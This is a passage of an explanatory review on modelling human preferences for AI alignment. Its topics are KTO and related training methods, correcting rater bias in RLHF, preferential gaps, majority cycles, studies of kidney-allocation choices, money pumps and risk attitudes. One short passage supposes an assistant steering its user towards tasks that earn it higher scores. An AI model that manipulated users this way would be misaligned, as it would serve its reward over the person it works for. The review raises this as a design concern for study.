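People can also plan well but choose badly because they have forgotten something. A person who has lost her phone may search several unlikely rooms, which will seem irrational to an observer who knows where the phone is. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model such a person as making the best choice given what she remembers.

They tested the idea in a simulated T-shaped maze. The person starts in a corridor, and a room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball. To earn the reward, she has to walk to the arm that contains the same object. At every step, each of her memories of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing.

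With perfect memory, she looks once and goes straight to the right arm. If each memory has a 40% chance of disappearing per step, she stays to look several times. Repeated looks help because the memory of one look has only a 22% chance of lasting three steps, while three memories of that age leave a 52% chance that she still remembers at least one. If the chance of forgetting rises to 70%, she walks back to check again. If she forgets everything immediately, she skips the room and guesses.

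An algorithm that assumed perfect memory might infer that she enjoys visiting the room. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm instead estimates her rate of forgetting, and after 100 steps it was off by less than one percentage point on average. They also trained an assistant that could remind her of the object or, for a larger penalty, tell her where to go. The assistant rarely interrupted people with good memories and gave more reminders to moderately forgetful ones. For people who would forget a reminder immediately, it more often gave directions.

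These people were all simulated with the same model of memory that the algorithm used to interpret them, and the algorithm had a full description of the maze. The results therefore show that the inference works when the model is correct. Zhu and colleagues say their model of memory is probably too simple for realistic cases.

### Prospect theory as a training objective

Modelling the biases of people who rate chatbot answers requires a theory of how people judge. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) used prospect theory in *KTO*, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. The method trains a language model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its main rival, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on comparisons between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

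KTO treats changes in the probability of an answer somewhat as prospect theory treats gains and losses of money. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the gain is

$$r=\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy from before training. The reference point *z*₀ is the average of *r* over the answers that the model now tends to give. The value of the answer is then

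$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if people marked it good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if people marked it bad}\end{cases}$$

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*) is the logistic function. Training minimises the average of λ − *v*, with the λ that matches the label. (This β sets how quickly the value levels off, and is not the rationality parameter.)

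When β is 0.1 and both λs are 1, raising a good answer's *r* from the reference point to 10 above it increases the answer's value from 0.5 to 0.73. Raising *r* from 50 to 60 above the reference point adds less than 0.005. The reference point also stops the model from improving its score through crude changes that raise *r* for everything it writes, because *z*₀ would rise as well.

KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and its S-shaped curve, on which each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original formula for the curve, which has an exponent of 0.88, because it made the calculations unstable. They also dropped the probability weights, arguing that people never see the full range of answers a model might give. Loss aversion is optional, and by default gains and losses count equally because both have a weight (λ) of 1.

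KTO trains the language model to do well on a curve like prospect theory's, on the assumption that people value answers that way. Unlike the models above, it does not work out what raters would prefer if they had no biases. In that sense, it accommodates a departure from standard utility models instead of correcting it.

The method works well in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same starting model in different ways, and the table shows how each version scored on a test of school mathematics and a test of mixed reasoning. ORPO is a slightly later method that needs no reference model.

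| Training method | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad answers counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good answers counting double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

KTO still beat DPO on both tests when it was trained on only one answer from each pair, which halved the data. In another experiment, the researchers threw away 90% of the good answers and gave the rest more weight. KTO still did better than DPO did with all the data.

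The table shows that the shape of the curve matters for training, but not that the curve works because it resembles human psychology. Counting bad answers double, the setting closest to Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion factor of 2.25, cut the reasoning score from 52.6 to 30.5. Both tests also have correct answers, so people's feelings about gains and losses don't affect the score.

Another possible explanation is that KTO handles bad data well. Far from the reference point the curve is almost flat, so a terrible answer marked as good by mistake hardly changes the model. The drawback, as Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, is that a good answer that is hard to learn may also have little effect.

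### Putting the probability weights back

DPO and KTO usually learn from a fixed collection of answers. Online methods have the model write new answers throughout training, which is slower but tends to work better. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) compared the two approaches for DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. At following instructions, the online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the fixed-data versions.

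Liu and colleagues explain the gap with the part of prospect theory that KTO had dropped. They suggest that training should use answers in proportion to how likely people think the model is to give them, and that freshly written answers come closer to this than old ones. To get the same benefit from old answers, they made two changes:

- They limited the influence of each token (a word or part of a word) by keeping the ratio of its new to its old probability between 0.22 and 4.48. They derive this limit as a special case of prospect theory's weights.
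- They kept updating the reference model, so that it stayed slightly behind the model in training.

With both changes, all three methods matched their online versions while learning from fixed data, and GRPO trained more than six times faster than it did online. The fixed answers had to be reasonably probable under the starting model.

Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, although the limit on tokens was needed to close the gap completely. The changes also helped with mathematics, where people's perception of probability should hardly matter. Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning still uses human language. They also assume, but do not test, that people misjudge the probabilities of a chatbot's answers as they misjudge the probabilities of prizes. KTO and its successor are therefore better evidence about how to train language models than about how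 people judge answers.

### Lowering β for answers that look biased

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct raters' biases directly. One of its examples is a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman about a woman named Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Asked whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people choose the second. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A reward model that learned from these people would give the wrong answer a higher score.

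Horter and colleagues have a second language model act as a judge. It looks at the question, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability *D* that the choice reflects a bias. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half and *k* sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.4 and *k* was 30. A choice with a *D* of 0.2 then gets a β of almost 1, while a choice with a *D* of 0.5 gets only 0.05 and has little effect on the reward model.

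Lowering β for every comparison would not help. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. The best-fitting scores put the biased answer 1.1 points ahead at a β of 1 and 11 points ahead at a β of 0.1. But if the correct choice gets a β of 1 and the three biased choices get 0.05 each, the correct answer is about 2.5 points ahead.

The larger experiment used roughly 29,000 questions designed to reveal 29 biases. Each question had a correct answer and an answer that someone with the bias would give. Horter and colleagues generated the raters' choices themselves, with three biased choices for every correct one. They trained a reward model on these choices and then used it to train a language model with GRPO.

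The resulting model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before any of this training. With a fixed β, training reduced the figure to under 2%. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, so it turned a 75% majority into near-unanimity. The researchers also varied the proportion of biased choices.

| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
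|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The smaller experiment used 205 questions, 21 of them for testing. The model trained with the judge's β gave 49.2% correct answers, compared with about 10% for the model trained with a fixed β. This was 8.3 percentage points better than the untrained model, but with so few questions the difference was not statistically significant.

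The smaller experiment also showed why the judge has to consider the rater's choice as well as the question. When β depended only on whether the question tended to provoke a bias, the model did no better than with a fixed β. This rule gives a low β to everyone who answers the Linda problem, including a statistician whose correct answer would be the most useful for training the reward model.

The method can correct only the biases that the judge recognises. In the larger experiment, the judge identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time on separate test pairs, but its accuracy varied widely between biases. Compared with training at a fixed β, the final model gained over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. The method also used some known answers, as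 Horter and colleagues checked the judge on 20 labelled examples for each bias and reversed its verdicts if they were usually wrong.

The simulated choices make it hard to tell whether the raters contributed anything. When the biased and correct answers were chosen equally often, the raters' choices overall did not indicate which was right, yet the model reached 82.7% accuracy, about the same as the judge. When biased choices outnumbered correct ones, the raters' choices favoured the wrong answer. The model may therefore have learned mainly from the judge, and a developer might have done as well by training on the judge's verdicts alone. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so they did not rule this out.

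Real raters know things about their own preferences that a judge does not, so a method that discounts only their biased choices could be more useful with real data than with simulated data. It would also be harder to check with real data, because a request for advice about whether to change jobs, unlike the Linda problem, usually has no correct answer. If a rater prefers the advice to stay, a judge may attribute this to a bias in favour of what she already has, when she simply likes her job. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

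## The view that no single utility function describes what people want

The noisy model and the bias-correcting models both assume that people have a reward function and that their errors obscure it. Some critics doubt that people have one. For example, someone thinking of leaving a secure job may care about money, her colleagues and doing useful work, but have no settled rate at which she would trade one for another. An algorithm that infers a single score from her choices would then be assigning rates she hasn't settled on herself.

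Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for this view at length in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call the usual approach "preferentist". It models people as approximate maximisers of utility and aims to satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They think preferences are the wrong target because people form them from something more basic.

### The reasons behind a preference

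In economics, a preference is only a ranking of one option above another. Tan and colleagues argue that people rank options for reasons, which draw on values such as honesty, beauty or health, and that a machine needs to understand those reasons to predict what people would want in a new situation. Suppose an employee refuses to write a misleading report, either because she values honesty or because she fears getting caught. A reward model could fit her refusal equally well in either case, but her reason would determine whether she still refused once she knew that nobody would check the report.

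A designer could add honesty to the utility function as a feature with its own weight. Tan and colleagues see merit in this but think it falls short. A fixed weight assumes that honesty can always be traded against other values. Judging whether an act is honest or helpful also takes more than detecting a feature, since telling whether an act helped someone requires working out what that person was trying to do.

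In one proposed model of choice, a person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs those values against one another as far as she can in that situation, and then decides. The weighing may leave some options unranked.

On this account, people often form preferences while choosing. The buyers who priced the torn music dictionary higher than the other one only when they saw both may have had no price in mind until someone asked. Preferences can also change later, as people learn about themselves, adapt to what is available or take up a new way of life. Tan and colleagues accept that a machine could sometimes aim at what a person would want if she were better informed. But if her values change and the old ones were not mistaken, better information won't determine which values the machine should serve.

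### When a small improvement doesn't settle the choice

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires completeness, which means that for any two options a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, which they call a preferential gap.

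A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from a tie. Suppose the move now comes with an extra 100 dollars a year, which she would obviously rather have than not. If staying and moving had been exactly equal, the money would decide the matter, because

$$u(\text{move}+\$100)>u(\text{move})=u(\text{stay})$$

If she still doesn't prefer moving, no utility function represents her preferences.

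Several formal models can represent such a gap, including rewards with several dimensions and utilities given as ranges. In one simple version, she has a range of acceptable weights. Suppose she thinks freedom deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight. She rates staying at 10 for freedom and 2 for security, and moving at 2 for freedom and 10 for security.

| | 40% weight on freedom | 60% weight on freedom |
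|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Move | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Move, with security raised to 11 | 7.4 | 5.6 |

She prefers one option to another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. The improved move is therefore better than the original move, but it is neither better nor worse than staying. A large enough improvement would make her prefer moving, because moving scores higher than staying at every weight once its security rating exceeds 14.

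Defenders of utility theory could say that she has an exact weight and just doesn't know it yet. Her hesitation would look the same if she had no exact weight. The difference matters for a machine, though, because more questions would help it find a hidden weight but would only prompt her to invent one if none existed. Tan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that some people's preferences really are incomplete.

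The Boltzmann model cannot represent a gap. If she chooses each option half the time, the model gives them equal rewards. If she also almost always takes the improved move over the original, the model predicts that she will almost always take the improved move over staying. This is the same mistake it made with the chatbot answer whose typo the developer had corrected.

### What an assistant should aim at

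Tan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks. People who buy groceries or plan a trip can usually say how much quality or comfort they would give up to save money, so a score limited to that task may represent them well. Reward functions are less suited to an assistant that works across many parts of a person's life. Tan and colleagues argue that such an assistant should meet the standards of its role and treat the user's preferences as information about how to do that.

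A good assistant in this sense would help the would-be emigrant compare the two countries without claiming to know which is better. It would let her values change without manipulating them, and it would refuse to help her harm others.

Tan and colleagues think RLHF already works partly this way. Developers often ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and the raters' replies are judgements about a standard more than reports of what they would enjoy. This affects how developers should handle disagreement among raters. If most raters fail to notice that an image demeans women, the majority verdict is poor evidence about harm, and Tan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect most.

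The proposal leaves open who sets the standards. Tan and colleagues say that the people with a stake in a system should negotiate them, which is hard to arrange for a product with users in many countries. Training on judgements of good assistance can still produce a single score for each answer, in which case the proposal changes what the score measures but not the mathematics.

A separate score for each task can give an assistant a reason to favour some tasks over others. Suppose an assistant earns 9 points on average for checking spelling and 4 for preparing a tax return, and maximises its total over all tasks. It would gain by steering its user towards spelling checks. Tan and colleagues suggest building an assistant that ranks outcomes within a given sequence of tasks but has no preference between sequences. It would then have no reason to influence which task comes next. They add that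 nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

### Cycles from consistent people

A single score may not represent a group's preferences, even if each person in the group has a complete and consistent ranking. Suppose 100 raters rank three chatbot answers as follows.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |
| 35 | C | A | B |

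Sixty raters prefer A to B, 65 prefer B to C, and 75 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, although no individual rater has cyclic preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 1780s. It differs from the cycles found with Butler and Pogrebna's gambles, where some individual students had cyclic preferences.

If every rater judges every pair, the Bradley–Terry model ranks C first, because C wins 110 comparisons, B wins 105 and A wins 85. The fitted scores predict that about 52% of raters prefer C to B, but only 35% do. Reinforcement learning would still push the chatbot towards always giving C. Xiao and colleagues' result about majority favourites doesn't apply, because no answer beats both of the others.

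Some researchers have therefore dropped the score and instead train a network to estimate the probability that people prefer one answer to another for the same prompt. This general preference model can represent a cycle, but it needs more information. For ten answers, it has to estimate 45 pairwise probabilities, whereas a score model needs only nine differences between scores.

Without scores, the developer also needs a new definition of the best behaviour. Rémi Munos and colleagues took one from game theory in 2024, in a method called Nash learning from human feedback. It looks for a policy π, meaning here a set of probabilities for giving each answer, that no rival policy π′ beats on average:

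$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')$$

For the 100 raters, this policy gives A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. Against a rival that always gives A, its chance of winning is

$$0.3\times0.5+0.5\times0.4+0.2\times0.75=0.5$$

where the first 0.5 in the sum of products comes from splitting ties evenly when both give A. The chance is also 50% against a rival that always gives B or always gives C. Any policy that always gave the same answer would do worse against some rival. For instance, always giving B would lose to A 60% of the time.

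The policy is a compromise for a chatbot that can't tell its users apart. A chatbot that could learn each user's ranking would give all of them their first choice, while this policy gives the 25 raters who like A best their first choice only 30% of the time. If people disagree because they want different things, learning what each person wants may help more than finding a better way to combine their answers.

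### What one reward can represent

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, studied how a cycle affects a reward model in practice. A reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding, and then computes a score from the list. If two answers have the same list, they get the same score. Dong and colleagues compare the model's predictions with the true share of people who prefer each answer, and split the error into two parts:

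$$\text{excess error}=\text{embedding loss}+\text{agreement cost}$$

The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement cost comes from preference patterns that the scores do not reproduce, even when the model distinguishes the answers.

In one example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time with two thirds of the votes. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a two-thirds share only when the winner's score is 0.69 higher than the loser's. A would therefore have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. No three scores can do this, because the differences around a cycle must add up to zero and these add up to 2.08.

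If the representation is too coarse to distinguish A from C, the merged answer wins half its comparisons with B on average, so the cycle disappears and a single score can fit the remaining comparisons. But the model can no longer represent people's preference for C over A. In this case, the total error is the same whether or not the representation distinguishes A from C, because the best-fitting model predicts 50% for every pair either way.

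Dong and colleagues also tested representations of different sizes on real data, including joke ratings and sushi rankings. More detailed representations had a lower embedding loss but a higher agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. They conclude that too much detail can make a reward model worse.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because a richer representation that keeps everything in the coarser one, as their theory assumes, can always reproduce the same scores without using the extra detail. The best possible fit therefore can't get worse, and a higher total error must come from restrictions on the scores or from how they were fitted. Their example supports the narrower claim that more detail does not enable a single score to express a cycle.

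### How people weigh kidney patients

Kidney allocation is a practical test of these ideas, because there are fewer donated kidneys than patients who need one, and researchers have proposed learning the public's priorities from comparisons between patients. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about such comparisons. One comparison came from a survey that Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues described in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024).

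| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Twelve of the 20 participants chose patient A. One of them thought ten more years might let a child grow up before losing a parent. Another felt the other considerations cancelled out and decided based on the waiting list. A participant who chose B also found the decision very difficult and based it on the extra years of life.

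Researchers usually model such choices by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Half of the participants treated at least some features differently. A few considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many, and one of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Some counted waiting time only if it was at least about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others thought dependents mattered only if they were young.

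Fixed weights can't represent these rules, but a more flexible utility function could, for example by giving the same bonus for one dependent as for two. A utility function is harder to fit to participants whose view of one patient depended on the other. One participant gave more weight to waiting time in the comparison above because the patients' other features seemed more alike. Another looked first at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close. If "close" means within five years, this rule produces a cycle among patients who would gain 10, 14 and 18 years and have two, one and no dependents.

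Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six said they were unsure about their decisions, and some wanted to know more about the patients. This fits Tan and colleagues' claim that people form preferences as they choose. However, the interviewers asked people to explain their decisions, which may have prompted some of the rethinking. The reasons people give also don't always match the reasons they acted on.

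### Asking the same question repeatedly

Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people change their answers when they aren't asked for reasons. In the larger of their two studies, participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled. The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

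Participants gave their own most common answer more than 99% of the time for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% of the time for the three contested pairs. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer. A survey that asked each contested question once would therefore miss a person's usual answer about one time in seven or eight.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why participants changed their answers. They took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer about the two patients in the table, and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients were close on a weighted score fitted to all of their choices.

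The Boltzmann model predicts the link between wavering and close scores. At β = 1, a person who gives the same answer 86% of the time fits a reward difference of 1.8. But people with a preferential gap might waver in the same way. Repeating the question can't distinguish these explanations, but slightly improving one option might. If adding a year to patient B's expected gain did not shift the answers of people who waver, a gap would be more plausible than a near-tie.

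Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session, using a standard method called a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Much of the disagreement between the same person's sessions evidently arises because a single session has too few questions to identify the person's rule, not because the rule changes from day to day. When the researchers simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without error, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

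### Learning a rule for each feature

The interviews led to a new model of individual choice, which Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It works in two stages. The model learns a rule for converting each feature into points, and then combines the points in a fixed way. In its simplest form,

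$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i)-h_i(b_i)\big]\Big)$$

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two patients' values for feature *i*, *h*ᵢ is the learned rule for that feature and σ is the logistic function. If every rule is a straight line, this is logistic regression, the standard method with fixed weights. Cousins and colleagues let each rule take any shape that never changes direction, so that more years of life can't count in a patient's favour at first and against her later. A rule can also depend on another feature.

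For example, suppose a person gives one point for having any dependents and one for having waited more than six years. A patient with two dependents and a seven-year wait gets two points, and a patient with one dependent and a three-year wait gets one. The model predicts this person will choose the first patient 73% of the time. A third dependent would make no difference, whereas a model with fixed weights would count it as much as the first dependent.

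Cousins and colleagues tested the model on 15 people from Boerstler and colleagues' smaller study and 40 from the larger one. They also tested it on five simulated decision makers, which they programmed with rules like those in the interviews. The table shows the average percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Smaller study | Larger study | Simulated deciders |
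|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 90 | 78 | 77 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Random forest | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Two-stage model | 90 | 90 | 89 |

For real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point better than logistic regression, and the standard deviation of each figure was about five points. Its advantage was clearer for the simulated deciders, but those used the kinds of rules it was designed to find. Fixed weights are evidently good enough to predict most people's choices between kidney patients, even if people don't think in those terms.

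The model is also meant to show how a person decides. For one participant, the learned rules gave much more importance to the first dependent than to the second, and counted extra years of life only for patients with no dependents. Logistic regression can't show either pattern, but it predicted 76% of this participant's choices, compared with 78% for the two-stage model, so there is only slight evidence that the rules describe how the person actually thinks. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to test whether people understand and trust the learned models.

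The model also keeps more of utility theory than its motivation suggests. Cousins and colleagues derive it from axioms about choice probabilities. One is that the order in which two patients appear doesn't affect the choice. Another is that a single continuous formula gives the probability of choosing A over C from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. With a further technical condition, they prove that every patient must have a single score and that the choice depends only on the difference between scores. Each person therefore still has a utility function, though not a linear one. The model can't represent the participant who gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, and Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real choices sometimes break their axioms.

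### Choosing without a complete ranking

Defenders of utility functions can reply that an agent must act, and that whatever it does amounts to ranking one option above the others. A hospital with one kidney, for example, has to give it to somebody. On this view, an agent that claims to have no ranking still has one, but nobody has examined it.

But choosing an option doesn't imply that it is better. A committee that can't rank two patients might toss a coin or go by the waiting list, and a slight improvement in one patient's prospects need not change its decision. An assistant can also act on a partial ranking. In the emigration example, it could advise against the original move, because the improved move is better at every acceptable weight, and let the user choose between the improved move and staying.

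The reply is stronger against a machine that acts many times without consulting anyone, because its designers have to determine what it will do in every case. This is true even setting aside whether others could exploit gaps in its preferences through a series of trades. Ortega and colleagues observed that one can always construct an objective that the machine's behaviour maximises. But that objective would describe the machine, and would not be evidence that its users had wanted those trade-offs all along.

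A kidney programme needs a rule that treats similar patients alike, and a published score may be the fairest way to provide one. Tan and colleagues' view is compatible with such a score if the people responsible for it present its weights as a decision they must justify. It would be a mistake to present the weights as a measurement of what the public already wanted, because half of the interviewees used rules that no fixed weights could reproduce, and some changed their minds while explaining their rules.

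Leaving options unranked also has a drawback, because people often ask for advice when they can't decide. If the would-be emigrant's assistant allowed any weight on freedom from 30% to 70%, instead of 40% to 60%, moving would need a security rating of nearly 21 instead of 14 before the assistant could recommend it. With a wide enough range, the assistant could recommend almost nothing, but if it used a narrow range to avoid this, it would be making part of her decision for her.

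## The view that agents should follow expected utility even where people do not

Some writers think that, under uncertainty, an agent should learn from a person what she wants and then pursue it by maximising expected utility, even if she would not do so herself. They do not think a machine that chooses for people should copy how people choose, just as someone who asks a machine to add up her bills does not want it to repeat her mistakes in arithmetic.

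In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, a 2025 post on a statistics blog, Jessica argues that critics who cite Allais or Ellsberg against decision theory confuse how people decide with how they should decide. If nobody can agree on a utility function, she suggests comparing the best choices under several plausible ones. Naudé adds that designers decide which agents to build, so they can leave out the aversion to unknown odds that Ellsberg found in people.

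Expected utility theory can be a standard for how agents should choose even if people don't follow it, but that doesn't show that a machine should follow it. The same defense would work for a rule of preferring whatever comes first in the alphabet. The best-known argument for following the theory is that a trader can get someone who breaks its axioms to pay for something she could have had for free.

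### A money pump against cyclic preferences

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 who can have one of three contracts:

- A is a full professorship at $5,000.
- B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

She prefers A to B and B to C, because a better title matters more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because the title doesn't make up for $1,000. She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes.

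The professor lost money because she treated each trade as her last. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this assumption is hard to justify. If she knew all three offers in advance, she would see that swapping C for B would lead her to buy back A. She prefers C to A, so she would stop after the first trade.

Gustafsson's answer is a version in which the dean asks for the money first:

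1. She can pay $20 to keep A, which ends the matter.
2. If she declines, she can take B, which also ends the matter.
3. If she declines again, she chooses between C and A.

At the third step she would choose C, so declining B at the second step would get her C. She prefers B to C, so she would take B. Declining to pay at the first step would therefore get her B. She prefers A to B, even with $20 less, so she pays. This time thinking ahead leads her to pay for A, which she could have kept for nothing by declining twice and then choosing it.

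Paying the $20 is sensible if she knows how she will choose later. Gustafsson objects to the preferences that put her in this position. He assumes that she knows the whole sequence, that her preferences stay the same, that at each step she considers only what she can still get, and that the dean knows her preferences and controls the offers.

### The Allais choices in sequence

A similar trap works on someone who makes both of Allais's choices. Each gamble is again a draw from a hundred tickets. She holds an 11% chance of $1 million, which pays on tickets 1 to 11. She would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million, which pays on tickets 1 to 10, so she gives a broker $10 to swap. The broker draws a ticket but reveals only whether it is one of the first eleven. If it is, she has ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million. The broker offers to replace this chance with a certain $1 million for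 another $10, which she pays if she prefers the certain million.

| Ticket drawn | If she makes the trades | If she had refused them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | $1 million, less $20 | $1 million |
| 12 to 100 | Nothing, less $10 | Nothing |

She is worse off whichever ticket comes up.

If she would rather keep the ten chances in eleven, the broker can use Allais's first choice instead, where tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million under either option. She starts with the riskier gamble and pays $10 to swap it for a guaranteed $1 million. If the ticket drawn is one of the first eleven, she pays another $10 to swap back. Whichever ticket is drawn, she again ends up with less money than if she had not traded.

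As with the dean, someone who sees the second trade coming will refuse the first. But the broker can charge her for removing the second trade. In the first version of the trap, he offers her the 10% chance of $5 million in two forms. One is free and lets her switch to the certain $1 million if the ticket is among the first eleven. The other costs $10 and doesn't let her switch. She knows she would switch if she could, which would leave her with only an 11% chance of $1 million. So she pays $10 for the second form, although she could have had the same gamble for free by not switching.

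*Money pumping*, an online essay, explains why the independence axiom protects an agent from these traps. If an agent that obeys the axiom swaps one lottery for a better one before a draw, it must get something better than it would have had for at least one result of the draw. Trades that it welcomes therefore can't return it to where it started for every result of the draw.

The traps assume that once the broker has spoken, the person choosing ignores what tickets 12 to 100 would have paid. A defender of the Allais choices may deny this and count the disappointment of missing a near-certain million as part of the outcome. Gustafsson objects that if people could describe outcomes as finely as they liked, any sequence of choices would count as rational. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. But Allais and his critics disagree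 about whether rationality requires indifference here, so the traps are unlikely to persuade anyone who already rejects the axiom.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent can also avoid the traps by making a plan and keeping to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. The professor can decide to keep contract A and refuse every offer. The Allais chooser can take the 10% chance of $5 million and refuse to swap it after the draw.

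With cyclic preferences, the professor can't plan for her favourite contract, because for each one there is another that she prefers. Gustafsson discusses a rule that still gives an answer. It rejects an option only if a second option is better than the first and also better than everything the first beats. The rule allows A, B or C, but rejects paying $20 for A, because getting A for free is better than that and also better than B, the only option that paying $20 for A beats.

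Plans also help an agent with gaps in its preferences. For the would-be emigrant described earlier, staying was neither better nor worse than either the original move or the slightly improved one. Her assistant might swap the improved move for staying, then staying for the original move, and end up with a worse option than it started with. It can prevent this by planning never to accept an option worse than one it has already given up. This plan never requires the assistant to act against a preference, because it had none between staying and the original move. The Allais chooser's plan is more demanding, since she has to turn down a certain million when she would rather have it.

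People often abandon such plans, but a designer can program a machine to keep them. The machine then has to remember what it has turned down and, in the Allais case, what might have happened. Two copies with different histories may choose differently from the same options, which makes the machine harder to predict. A plan may also fail to cover an offer that nobody foresaw.

Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice runs into trouble when spelled out in detail. He concludes that money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, but that only something close to a money pump supports continuity. A designer can accept a weaker conclusion, that a machine that breaks the axioms needs a rule for handling sequences of choices, while one that maximises expected utility with foresight avoids money pumps without such a rule.

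### Risk-weighted expected utility

The rival view is that the agent should adopt the person's own risk attitude. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), an OpenAI-funded report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the example of two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance, but Kate books the dull restaurant. An assistant that maximised expected utility with these values would send them both to try for the fashionable one.

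A concave utility function can explain ordinary caution about money, but not Kate's choice, because the numbers already measure how much she values each dinner. Thoma (2022) observes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that engineers usually understand utility as this kind of measure. An agent that maximises average utility in this sense can't be cautious about utility itself.

In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. If every life counts equally, the gamble has the higher expected value, 1.5 lives against 1. But Thoma expects many people would save the one for certain, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral.

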